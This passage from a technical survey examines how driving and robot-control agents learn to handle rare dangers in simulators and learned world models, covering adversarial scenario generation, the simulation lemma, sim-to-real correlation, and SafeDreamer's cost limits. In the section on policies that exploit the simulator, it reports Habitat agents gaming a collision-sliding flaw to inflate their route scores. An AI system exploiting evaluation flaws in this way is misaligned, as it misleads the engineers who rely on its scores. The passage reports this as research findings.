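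The result for generated attacks is less general than it looks because the test used new scenes but the same method of attack as training. Recorded traffic is a fairer test, although the recorded vehicles can't react to the agent. The agent still crashed in 13% of those clips, which is far from acceptable driving. CAT generates attacks by vehicles but not by pedestrians or cyclists. Unlike STRIVE, it doesn't search during training for a way to escape each attack, so some of its attacks may be unsurvivable.

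### Returning to the moments before a failure

A simulator can save a situation and restart from it. If a car crashes 40 seconds into a route, an engineer can rewind the simulation so that the driving agent practises only the part that went wrong. The restart has to be early enough for the scenario to be survivable. Half a second before impact, the car can do little but brake, while 5 seconds before impact it may be able to avoid the danger altogether.

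In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) built a library of dangerous starting conditions for adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows one other vehicle along a straight simulated road. Four numbers defined each scenario: the two starting speeds, the gap between the vehicles and the front vehicle's target speed. After each round of training, the researchers ran a search of 8,192 scenarios and added the ones in which the vehicles came closest to colliding to the library. In the next round, half of the episodes started from the library and half from random conditions.

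Adaptive multilevel splitting was the best of the five search methods. It runs random scenarios, keeps those that pass a danger threshold, generates more like them, and repeats this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the scenarios pass each threshold, five thresholds are enough to reach events with a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Dagdanov and colleagues tested the trained agents on 1,000 risky scenarios that the agents had not seen. The agent trained with multilevel splitting crashed in 27 of them, compared with 182 for the agent trained with random search and 328 for the agent trained with a search over an evenly spaced grid. Repeated rounds of training also reduced crashes in randomly drawn scenarios, so the gain extended to ordinary conditions. The risky test scenarios came from three of the search methods, including multilevel splitting, which may explain part of the difference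 between agents.

They also ran a standard car-following formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, through the same 1,000 scenarios. It never crashed, though on average it came closer to crashing than the trained agents did. This is an easy and convincing check that the scenarios can be solved, since a driver that reacts only to the present situation survived all of them. It also shows that the best trained agent was worse at avoiding collisions than a short formula.

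*Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a restart method called RARE. The main test was a small racing game on a grid, where a car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall and its attempts to accelerate sometimes fail at random. RARE keeps an archive of situations the agent has visited, with priority to those that were unfamiliar or where the agent's predictions of its future reward were inconsistent. Every 10,000 episodes, it runs the current policy many times from each archived situation and from the original starting line. It then concentrates training on the situations with the most room for improvement.

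On one map, an agent trained by a standard method reached the goal from the original start with probability 0.5. The probability was 0.65 for Go-Explore, an earlier method that restarts from rarely visited situations, and 0.74 for RARE. This test used an ordinary start, but on the map where the agent had trained. The averages in the main comparison also leave out training runs in which the agent never learned to reach the goal.

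### Choosing scenarios by regret

RARE measures room for improvement by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable result and the agent's current one:

Regret(s) = v*(s) − v_π(s),

where v*(s) is the value of situation s under the best possible policy and v_π(s) is its value under the current one. Suppose that an agent survives 30% of the time on an icy bend where no policy could do better, and 60% of the time at a junction where the best policy would survive 95% of the time. Choosing by failure rate would send it back to the bend, where it has nothing left to learn. Choosing by regret sends it to the junction, where the regret is 0.35.

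Gros and colleagues tested this on a map with narrow passages, where random failures to accelerate limit how well any policy can do. A version of RARE that chose situations by the agent's results alone spent too much training on those passages. The version that used regret reached the goal more often.

Nobody knows the best achievable result in advance, so RARE uses the best result it has recorded so far in similar situations. If the agent has never escaped a hard emergency, the best recorded result is the agent's own poor one. The estimated regret is then close to zero, as it would be for an emergency that no agent could escape. RARE reduces the risk of overlooking escapable emergencies by giving every archived situation a minimum chance of selection.

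In PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, one network designs environments for two agents, the one in training and a second used for comparison. The designer's reward is how much better the second agent does than the one in training. The designer earns nothing for an impossible environment, because both agents fail, but it also earns nothing for a survivable danger that both still find too hard. Prioritised level replay, from Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, needs no designer. It draws environments from a random generator and returns to those where the agent's predictions of its own reward were least accurate, because large errors suggest that it still has something to learn there.

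Both methods improved results in environments that the agents had not seen in training, but these were mazes and video-game levels. Regret filters out scenarios that are impossible to solve, but not ones that are implausible. That hardly matters in a maze, where any layout will do, but an agent could have high regret in a traffic scene that no real driver would create.

### Self-play

In self-play, every vehicle in the simulation runs a copy of the same policy and tries to reach its own destination, so no vehicle has to be designated as an attacker. Near misses happen because the roads are crowded and the policy drives badly at first, and the traffic improves as the policy learns. Since every vehicle is penalized for crashing, training gives the policy no incentive to create unsurvivable situations.

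In 2025, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple applied this to driving with a fast simulator called GIGAFLOW. Their policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any recordings of human drivers. It then beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks, some of them based on recorded human traffic, so the gain held in ordinary scenarios from outside its own simulator. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. That figure depends on how the simulated traffic behaves, so it can't be used as a crash rate for public roads.

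Self-play can also produce implausible traffic, because copies of one policy can settle on conventions that people don't share, such as who goes first through a narrow gap. Once the copies all drive well, they probably also produce few of the dangers that drunk or inattentive drivers cause. The benchmarks with recorded traffic test to some extent whether a policy's conventions match people's, but recordings of ordinary driving also contain few drunk or inattentive drivers.

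### Changing one driver's decision

Many scenes stay safe because one driver does something sensible, such as waiting at a junction. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) generates dangerous scenarios by simulating what would have happened if that driver had not done so. It uses a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until realistic paths for all the vehicles remain. The model works with positions on a map, unlike systems such as the Waymo World Model, which generate sensor data.

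CounterScene first looks for the vehicle whose behaviour is preventing the most danger. At a junction, it scores a pair of vehicles by dividing their relative speed by the gap between their arrival times plus half a second. Two vehicles with a relative speed of 10 metres per second score 5 if they arrive 1.5 seconds apart and 2 if they arrive 4.5 seconds apart. As the model removes the noise, CounterScene steers the chosen vehicle towards the point where the paths cross and shrinks the gap in arrival times. The other vehicles respond as the model predicts.

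In simulations of 8 to 10 seconds on nuScenes, the car collided in 22.7% of scenes with CounterScene, compared with 12.3% for the closest competing method and 15.3% for STRIVE. CounterScene's generated paths deviated from the recorded ones by an average of 1.88 metres, compared with 2.09 for the closest competitor. These comparisons use only 100 scenes, and the numbers are noisy. The competitor's collision rate rises from 5% at 6 seconds to 18% at 7 seconds, where it equals CounterScene's, then falls to 9% at 8 seconds.

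Choosing the right vehicle affected realism more than the collision rate. When Jing and colleagues replaced their selection rule with a random choice, the collision rate fell only from 11% to 10%, but the average distance from the recorded paths grew from 0.72 to 1.02 metres. Forcing a crash with a vehicle that would not otherwise have been in the way requires stranger driving. Distance from the recording is an imperfect measure of plausibility, because even a small edit can produce a manoeuvre that no driver would make.

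These results all describe the generated scenes. Jing and colleagues did not train a driving policy on them, so they have not shown any gain in safety on either held-out or ordinary scenarios. They also do not report checking whether the scenarios are solvable. Two of their five illustrated examples are rear-end collisions, the type of crash that STRIVE most often found no way to avoid. In one, the vehicle behind speeds up, and in the other, it fails to brake.

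## How a simulator's errors become the agent's errors

A realistic, survivable scenario can still teach an agent the wrong response, because the simulator may miscalculate the response's effects. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a robot can learn a recovery step that makes it slip on real tiles.

### Defining the two gaps

Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap mainly through two averages, one for dynamics (how the world responds) and one for perception (what the sensors report):

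G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(·|s, a) ‖ T_real(·|s, a) ) ]

G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(·|s) ‖ O_real(·|s) ) ]

Here T(·|s, a) gives the probability of each possible next situation after action a in situation s, O(·|s) gives the probability of each possible sensor reading, and D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Both averages run over situations that occur in the real environment. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy π:

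G_perf(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the policy's expected total reward.

Both gaps can be small even when the simulator gets an emergency badly wrong. If D runs from 0 to 1, a situation that takes up one step in 100,000 can add at most 0.00001 to the average, however wrong the simulator is about it. The performance gap is also an average, and a policy that fails equally often in simulation and in reality has a performance gap of zero. A large reality gap does not always make a policy fail. Aljalbout and colleagues consider eliminating the reality gap neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences that remain.

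Engineers can check a simulator's dynamics without running a new policy on the robot. They replay the actions from a real recording in the simulator and measure how far the simulated states drift from the recorded ones. They can only do this for a rare danger if they have a recording of it.

### Where emergencies make the gap worse

Dynamics errors are often worst when things touch. Real materials deform, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators usually replace all this with contact at single points or with simple springs and dampers to save computing time. A walking robot touches the ground with its feet, and engineers can tune the simulator to match that contact. A falling robot can land on an elbow, a hip or its head, and engineers are much less likely to have tuned the simulator for those contacts.

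The battery is another source of dynamics errors. Motor torque depends on voltage, which drops under a heavy load by an amount that varies with the battery's temperature and age. Simulators rarely model this drop. It makes little difference at an easy walk, but a robot that throws out a leg to catch itself draws a lot of current and may get less torque than it did in simulation.

Many simulators add random noise with a fixed spread to each sensor reading. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise varies with motion, temperature and lighting, and that successive errors tend to be related. A robot's readings are therefore likely to be less reliable in a fast fall than in the gentle movements engineers normally use to measure the noise.

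Actuation errors include delay. Most simulated motors deliver the commanded torque at once, while real motors lag and their gears add to the lag. In ordinary walking, a robot can make up for a late correction with another one, but when a humanoid has only 0.4 seconds before impact, a 100-millisecond delay uses up a quarter of that time.

System design covers the safety mechanisms that engineers build into real robots but usually leave out of simulators. A robot may have virtual walls it is not allowed to cross, or a routine that gradually stops it when it loses its communication link. These mechanisms are most likely to activate during an emergency, and a policy trained without them has not learned what to do when they override its commands.

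### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds how far a policy's value in simulation can be from its value in reality. Lobel and Parr prove the lemma and give a tighter version in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the simulator gets them right, but its probabilities for the next situation are slightly off. The lemma measures this error by *total variation*, the largest difference between any event's probability in the simulator and its probability in reality. If the total variation is at most ε = 0.001, the simulated probability of any event in the next step is within 0.1 percentage points of the real one.

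Let V(s) be the policy's real value from situation s, V̂(s) its simulated value, and Δ the largest difference between them in any situation. P and P̂ are the real and simulated probabilities of the next situation when the agent follows the policy. Since the immediate reward is the same in both, any difference comes from what happens next:

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

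The first sum is the effect of getting this one step wrong. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a share ε of the probability changes the sum by at most ε/(1 − γ). The second sum is the effect of errors in all later steps, which is at most Δ. Therefore

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. If the simulator's error is 0.001 per step, the simulated value can be wrong by as much as 9.9. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice in the error bound because every step can be wrong and each error can affect all the reward that follows.

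Lobel and Parr noticed that this calculation counts some errors more than once, since probability that the simulator has already misplaced can't be misplaced again. With ε = 0.02, the formula allows an error of 198 out of 100, which is meaningless. They instead tracked how much the real and simulated probabilities still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and obtained

Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

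This gives 9.0 for an error of 0.001 and 66 for an error of 0.02.

They proved that no tighter bound is possible by constructing an example that reaches it. An agent receives a reward of 1 at each step while it stays in a good situation, and nothing after it leaves. In one environment it never leaves, while in the other it leaves with probability ε at each step and can never return. If the first environment is the simulator and the second is reality, the example describes a fatal accident that the simulator leaves out. With ε = 0.001, the policy's value is 100 in simulation and 91 in reality.

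The possible loss doubles when engineers use the simulator to choose a policy. The simulated score may be 9 too high for the policy they choose and 9 too low for the policy that is actually best, so the chosen policy can be up to 18 worse than the best.

The lemma in this form requires the error to be small in every situation, which nobody can check. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version that has a looser constant but requires the error to be small only on average over the situations the policy visits in simulation. But an average error of 0.001 could come from a simulator that is slightly wrong everywhere, or from one that is completely wrong in one of every 1,000 situations visited.

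### Why the lemma says little about rare dangers

A much better simulator might have an error of only 0.00001 per step. Over a run of 1,000 steps, the real and simulated probabilities would still overlap by at least 0.99999^1,000, or about 99%, so the simulated probability of a catastrophe during the run could be wrong by up to about 0.01. If the true probability is 0.0001, the simulator could make the catastrophe impossible or about 100 times too common.

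With γ = 0.99, the lemma limits this simulator's error in value to about 0.1 out of 100, which would be excellent by the standard of expected reward. But to guarantee that its probability of the catastrophe is within 50% of the true value, its error per step would have to be below 0.00000005.

Engineers could hardly confirm even the larger figure. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 real observations of a particular situation, all without the outcome missing from the simulator, to show that its real probability in that situation is below 0.00001. For a dangerous situation, they are unlikely to have more than a handful.

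All of this describes the worst case. The error would reach the limit only if it pushed towards the catastrophe at every step. Real errors often push in different directions, and a policy that senses a deviation can correct it. ANYmal's policy for getting up, for example, rarely failed after real falls, although it had trained in an imperfect simulator. Total variation also exaggerates small differences in physical movement. If a simulator predicts that a foot will land at one exact point and the real foot lands a tenth of a millimetre away, the total variation is 1, the highest possible, although the difference is harmless.

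Engineers therefore can't use the lemma to predict how badly a robot will do. It does show that a simulator with a small average error can still be wrong about how often a rare catastrophe happens. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, since the bound can't be tightened, improvement has to come from changing what learned simulators are trained to get right.

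### Policies that exploit the simulator

Training searches for policies that score well in simulation, and a policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator's errors raise its score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate of the policy's performance *simulation optimisation bias*.

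Suppose two policies would each succeed in 80% of real trials, and a simulator's estimate for each is independently 5 percentage points too high or too low, with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But an engineer who picks the policy with the higher score will see 85% three times out of four and 75% otherwise, which averages 82.5%. With ten such policies, the highest score is almost always 85%.

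In general, let J(θ) be the true average score of a policy with parameters θ over the conditions it could meet, and let Ĵ(θ) be its score in simulation, which is right on average for each policy. The bias is

b = E[max over θ of Ĵ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0.

The highest score any policy gets in simulation can't, on average, underestimate how well that policy really performs. That score is always at least as high as the simulated score of the truly best policy, which is right on average. Training a neural network means choosing from a very large number of policies, because the network has so many possible settings.

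Muratore and colleagues give the example of a person in a catapult, on either Mars or Venus, who can adjust the spring and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The best setting after a few trials suits the mix of planets in those trials, so it seems better than it later turns out to be. More trials reduce this bias, which is an argument for domain randomisation, or training across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters. But the mathematics relies on the assumption that reality comes from the same distribution as the simulators, so adding more simulators doesn't help if they all leave out ice.

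The scenario searches described earlier are biased in the opposite direction. Because they look for the agent's worst crashes, they tend to select scenarios that the simulator makes more dangerous than they would be in reality, so some of the crashes they find may be impossible in the real world.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found that agents exploited the way Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, handled collisions. When a robot in Habitat hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as in many simulators, because sliding makes control smoother for human players. Agents trained to reach a goal by a short route learned to press into obstacles and slide around them. The scoring rule measured each move as a straight line, so a slide around a corner counted as a shortcut through the wall, and some routes scored as shorter than the shortest possible one. The real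 robot, a small wheeled machine called LoCoBot, has bump sensors that force it to stop on contact, one of the safety mechanisms that simulators leave out.

In scanned homes and offices, the agents trained with sliding scored between 0.56 and 0.66 for route efficiency, where 1 means reaching every goal by the shortest path. When Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off, the same agents scored between 0.32 and 0.36, so sliding had clearly inflated their simulated scores. Kadian and colleagues write that such policies fail disastrously on a real robot, but in a real room their three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it. The two groups also trained with different amounts of noise in the robot's movements, so the effect of sliding on the real robot's performance is uncertain.

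### Dangers that look like something else

Some errors occur because the agent cannot distinguish situations that require different actions. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. Its internal description of the road includes a vehicle's size and colour but nothing that distinguishes an ambulance from a big white car. The agent should pull over for the ambulance but not for the white car, yet it receives the same input for both and so responds to them in the same way.

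If the car can't tell an ambulance from other big white vehicles, it needs a sensor or a description of the road that separates them. More practice in the simulator can't solve the problem, however accurate the physics, and retraining on real ambulances would make the car pull over for every big white vehicle. If the car's cameras and network could already tell them apart and the simulator merely lacked ambulances, adding ambulances to the simulator would be enough.

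Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an observation a *blind spot* if the agent's chosen action would be a serious mistake in at least one of the real situations that produce that observation. Standard ways of estimating an agent's uncertainty can miss blind spots, because the same input appeared many times in training and the estimated uncertainty is therefore low.

One remedy is to predict where the agent is likely to have blind spots and ask for help there. A person either performs the task or watches the agent and corrects it, and a model learns which observations tend to come with mistakes. The same observation can be labelled safe one time and dangerous the next, so the method first combines the labels to estimate how noisy they are. It also oversamples the dangerous cases, because blind spots can be rare. Corrections were informative because they referred directly to what the agent did.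 Demonstrations sometimes missed important mistakes, because a competent person may never get into the situations where the agent would go wrong.

The method predicted blind spots better than simpler approaches in two simulated games. It depends on blind spots correlating with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size. The agent also needs time to ask and wait for an answer, which a car might get by slowing down but a falling robot doesn't have.

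### Rehearsed dangers in unfamiliar places

An agent can fail even when the simulator is perfect. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of simulated environments and tested them on new ones. The rules and dangers stayed the same and only the layout changed, so there was no reality gap.

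The first environment was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with one goal and one square of lava. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping on the lava counted as a catastrophe. A deep Q-network, a standard method, could perform perfectly on 1,000 training grids and still walk into lava on new ones. Kenton and colleagues note that in earlier experiments on similar grids, 10,000 training environments were enough for perfect results, so more varied training can solve the problem in a world this small.

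Two changes reduced the catastrophes significantly. One was to train nine networks separately and average their estimates of how good each action was, which often offset a single network's mistake. The other was to add a separate network that learned from recorded catastrophes to recognise and block dangerous actions. When trained on more than 100 grids, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the standard agent, probably because the blocker also stopped safe actions.

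Similar methods did not help significantly in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this is because the mistake comes several steps before the catastrophe. Once the agent has jumped badly, nothing it does in mid-air can save it. Combining five agents' predictions of future reward with a measure of their disagreement did help to predict a catastrophe one step ahead when the agents had trained on only 10 levels, but it helped less over longer periods and with more training levels. A warning one step before landing in lava is of little use to the agent. In many real emergencies, too, the mistake that matters comes earlier, as when a car skids because it entered a bend too fast.

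These are small games with small networks, and agents trained on far more varied environments may do much better. But they separate the effects of inaccurate physics from those of too little variety in training, which tests on real robots tend to mix. If a robot fails in an unfamiliar building, engineers may blame the simulator's physics when the problem is that the robot practised in too few buildings.

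### How well simulated scores predict real ones

A simulator with many errors can still help engineers choose between policies if the policies that score higher in simulation also do better in reality. Kadian and colleagues measured this with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

Researchers scanned a real room with cardboard obstacles and ran nine agents on the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy, 405 runs in each. With the settings from a 2019 public navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. With sliding turned off and no simulated motion noise, the correlation rose to 0.844. For route efficiency, the simulator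 then ranked 5 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from 9.

The improved figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Kadian and colleagues chose the best of 22 combinations of settings using the same nine agents and the same room, which introduces its own selection bias. The best setting for motion noise was zero, which they take as a sign that their noise model did not match the real robot.

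Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did the same for robot arms whose policies had learned from real data. For their simulated test scenes, called SIMPLER, they adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it reproduced recorded movements, and placed images of the real background behind the simulated objects, but did not try to copy reality exactly. Over about 1,500 test episodes, simulated and real performance were strongly correlated.

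Li and colleagues warn that r can change a lot with small measurement errors when the policies are about equally good. They added a measure called mean maximum rank violation, which gives more weight to ranking errors that would lead an engineer to choose a much worse policy. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. If three policies really succeed 80%, 60% and 58% of the time and the simulator swaps the last two, the result is only 0.013. If it reverses the whole order, the result is 0.21.

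A simulator whose results match real tests in one set of scenes doesn't always match them in another. *AutoEval* (2025) compared SIMPLER's simulated tests with real tests run by people, in one existing scene and one built for the comparison. AutoEval's automated tests on a real arm agreed with the human-run tests better than SIMPLER did.

Recent work replaces the hand-built simulator with a video-generating world model. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements closely, but was less accurate at showing how objects respond to being handled. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.989 between eight policies' results in its world model and their results on RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real-world tests. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports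 a correlation of r = 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 sessions.

The test in RoboWorld is more demanding because it is closed-loop. The policy reacts to the generated video, so errors can build up. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model receives a sequence of actions the policy has already chosen and predicts their outcome. Both use a language model to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded, which adds another possible source of error.

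### Why agreement on common tasks does not cover rare ones

Suppose three policies complete a task in about 60%, 75% and 90% of real trials, and cause a serious accident in 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 trials, respectively. A simulator that reproduces everything except the accidents would score them at 60%, 75% and 90%. Even if each accident counts as a failed trial in reality, the correlation between simulated and real success rates is above 0.9999. An engineer who relied on that correlation would choose the most capable policy, which causes 100 times as many accidents as the safest one.

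Ordinary real-world tests are unlikely to reveal the mistake. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance per session has only about a 9% chance of happening in 90 sessions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations between simulated and real scores across four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation. That is useful for choosing between ordinary policies, but the 20 starting positions for each task all came from the simulator's training distribution, where it should be most accurate.

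A simulator's errors can also be concentrated in the agent's failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video models with a physics simulator on tasks for two-armed robots. The baseline video model tended to show failed grasps as successes, and a line fitted to its results implies that a policy that never succeeds would score about 9%. The study's own model reduced the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7.1 points is still far too large for estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The study also measured these errors against another simulator, not real robots.

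How accurate a simulator appears also depends on which policies engineers used to check it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that visits new situations or exploits a flaw in the model. A policy trained for emergencies is likely to visit new situations, and training in a simulator rewards any policy for exploiting flaws that raise its score.

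Some researchers have begun to ask that simulated tests do more than rank policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists a policy's risk profile among the things a simulated test should preserve, although one of its main proposed measures is still the correlation between success rates. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, argue that task success and general robustness count as evidence of safety only when researchers tie them to a specific reduction in hazards.

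The most direct way to get such evidence is to cause the danger deliberately. Engineers can knock a real robot down 50 times, repeat the same pushes in simulation and compare the damage. This takes far fewer trials than waiting for the robot to fall naturally, because every trial tests how the agent copes once the danger has begun. But 50 falls without serious damage would still be consistent with a true rate of serious damage of up to 6% per fall, and they would cover only the kinds of fall that the engineers had thought to stage.

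## Rehearsal inside a learned world model

A world model learns from recordings, so it can pick up effects that hand-written physics leaves out, such as a soft floor or a drop in battery voltage. It can only do this if the recordings contain those effects, and they may contain very little about rare dangers.

The usual training loop goes as follows:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the program records each situation, action, reward and next situation.
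2. A network learns from the recordings to predict the next situation and the reward.
3. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action, the network predicts the result, the policy responds to the prediction, and so on for a set number of steps.
4. Reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards actions that led to more predicted reward.
5. The improved policy acts in the real environment and adds new recordings, and the loop starts again.

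Running the policy in the real environment again corrects the model. If the model wrongly predicts that a shortcut is safe, the policy takes the shortcut, and the next round of training includes a recording of what happened. When the mistake is dangerous, correcting the model this way requires a real accident.

### From Dyna to Dreamer

Richard Sutton built an early version of this loop, called Dyna, in the early 1990s. Its model was a table of what had followed each action in each square of a maze. After every real step, the agent updated the table and then practised on several remembered steps as if they had just happened. In the example from Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent without this practice took about 25 attempts to learn a nearly optimal route. With 5 practice steps per real step it took about 5 attempts, and with 50 it took 3.

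Sutton also changed the maze partway through. When a wall blocked the learned route, the agent ran into it, corrected its table and found another way. But when a shorter route opened up, the agent kept using the old one, because its table still showed a wall there and it never went back to check. Sutton solved this by adding a bonus for actions the agent had not tried for a long time. This works in a maze because a wasted step does almost no harm.

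Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses neural networks instead of a table, because a table can't hold every possible camera image. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, another predicts how the list will change after an action, and a third predicts the reward. Dreamer trains its policy on the compressed lists, so rollouts take little computation. A rollout typically lasts about 15 steps, and a further network, the critic, estimates the reward that would have followed. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the third version of Dreamer was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a staged curriculum. It learned by playing for up to 100 million steps, with no limit on how often it could die.

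*DayDreamer* (2022) applied Dreamer to four physical robots without a hand-written simulator. A four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. The researchers then pushed it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand the pushes or get up quickly. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents *DayDreamer* as an early demonstration that the method extends from simulated to physical systems. The world model let the robot learn a lot from a few pushes, but the robot still had to experience those pushes in the real world.

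In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained their agent, Dreamer 4, on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without letting it interact with the game during training. The world model first learned to predict the recorded video. The agent then learned to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally improved its policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the world model.

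Dreamer 4 was tested in 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven games. Compared with imitation alone, practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest items. This is good evidence that an agent can learn things by practising only in a world model that it could not learn by imitation, though 0.7% would be a poor success rate for an emergency manoeuvre.

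### Keeping costs within a limit

Dreamer maximises reward, so a collision matters only as much as the reward function makes it matter. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, gave harmful events a separate score, called the cost, and set a limit on it. Training looks for a policy π that achieves

maximum J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and b is the limit. The world model learns to predict costs as well as rewards, and a second critic estimates the costs that would follow after a rollout ends. To enforce the limit, SafeDreamer uses a standard method from optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

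max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ[J_C(π) − b].

The multiplier λ sets how heavily training weighs cost against reward. While the agent's costs are above the limit, training raises λ, so the policy gives up more reward to avoid them. When costs fall below the limit, λ can fall too. In the earlier example of a car deciding whether to brake at a cue, the best policy depended on whether the engineer had set the collision penalty above or below 1,111. With a cost limit, the engineer specifies how much harm is acceptable, and training finds the penalty.

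One version of SafeDreamer also uses the world model while the agent is acting. It generates many action sequences, predicts the cost and reward of each, and keeps those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If enough remain, it favours the ones with the highest predicted reward; otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest predicted cost.

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera input, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower safety penalties. Its penalties were close to zero, which other methods had struggled to achieve even though a robot could avoid all penalties by standing still.

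A rare danger is harder to learn to avoid than the obstacles in these tasks. The agents trained among obstacles for 2 million steps, so they had many chances to record collisions and learn what leads to them. In addition, the limit applies to the average cost, so a policy could stay within a strict limit while ignoring a rare catastrophe. A catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 per episode adds only 0.01 to the average.

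*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies a similar approach to driving, using a Dreamer world model that learns from a fixed set of driving data and predicts safety along with each rollout. Because the agent can't add new collisions to the set, the predictions of danger depend on what the data already contains.

### Recordings in which nothing goes wrong

Careful drivers produce few recordings of crashes. Suppose a fleet of cars records 10,000 occasions on which another vehicle cuts in closely, and the driver brakes every time and avoids a crash. The recordings don't show whether braking prevented the crashes or close cut-ins are harmless, and a network that learns only to predict the next images can fit the data either way. If the policy then keeps its speed during a rollout, the model may show the other vehicle pulling away, and the policy learns that it doesn't need to brake.

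Hafner and colleagues guarded against a related problem: training the network that predicts what happens next on successes could have made its predictions too optimistic. Half of their training sequences came from all parts of the recorded play, and the other half showed players completing a task. The policy imitated only the successful half, while the prediction network learned only from the general half. They could do this because the general recordings included plenty of failures. Recordings of ordinary driving contain almost no crashes, so sampling them differently would not provide enough examples.

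*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured the effect on two video world models, Vista and GEM. The researchers took 100 dashcam recordings of accidents involving the car with the camera. They gave each model a single frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. The model then generated the next 25 frames. People who could not see which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision.

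When the starting frame came from about half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. Both generated collisions even less often from earlier frames. Very little is uncertain half a second before impact, so the difficulty of long-range prediction can't explain these results.

Collisions were most often missing from the generated videos because the car with the camera left its given path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In other videos, the two vehicles moved at the same speed, so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. Together, these outcomes made up nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest of the collision-free videos, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded from the picture. In one scene, the car hit a van that crossed in front of it, but in Vista's version the van vanished and in GEM's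 the car stopped.

A simulated car that leaves its given path is particularly harmful for training. If the policy chooses to drive on but the model shows the car braking, reinforcement learning credits the choice to drive on with the result of braking. One would expect this error if drivers in the data nearly always braked, but the experiment doesn't prove that this was the cause.

### Adding real accidents

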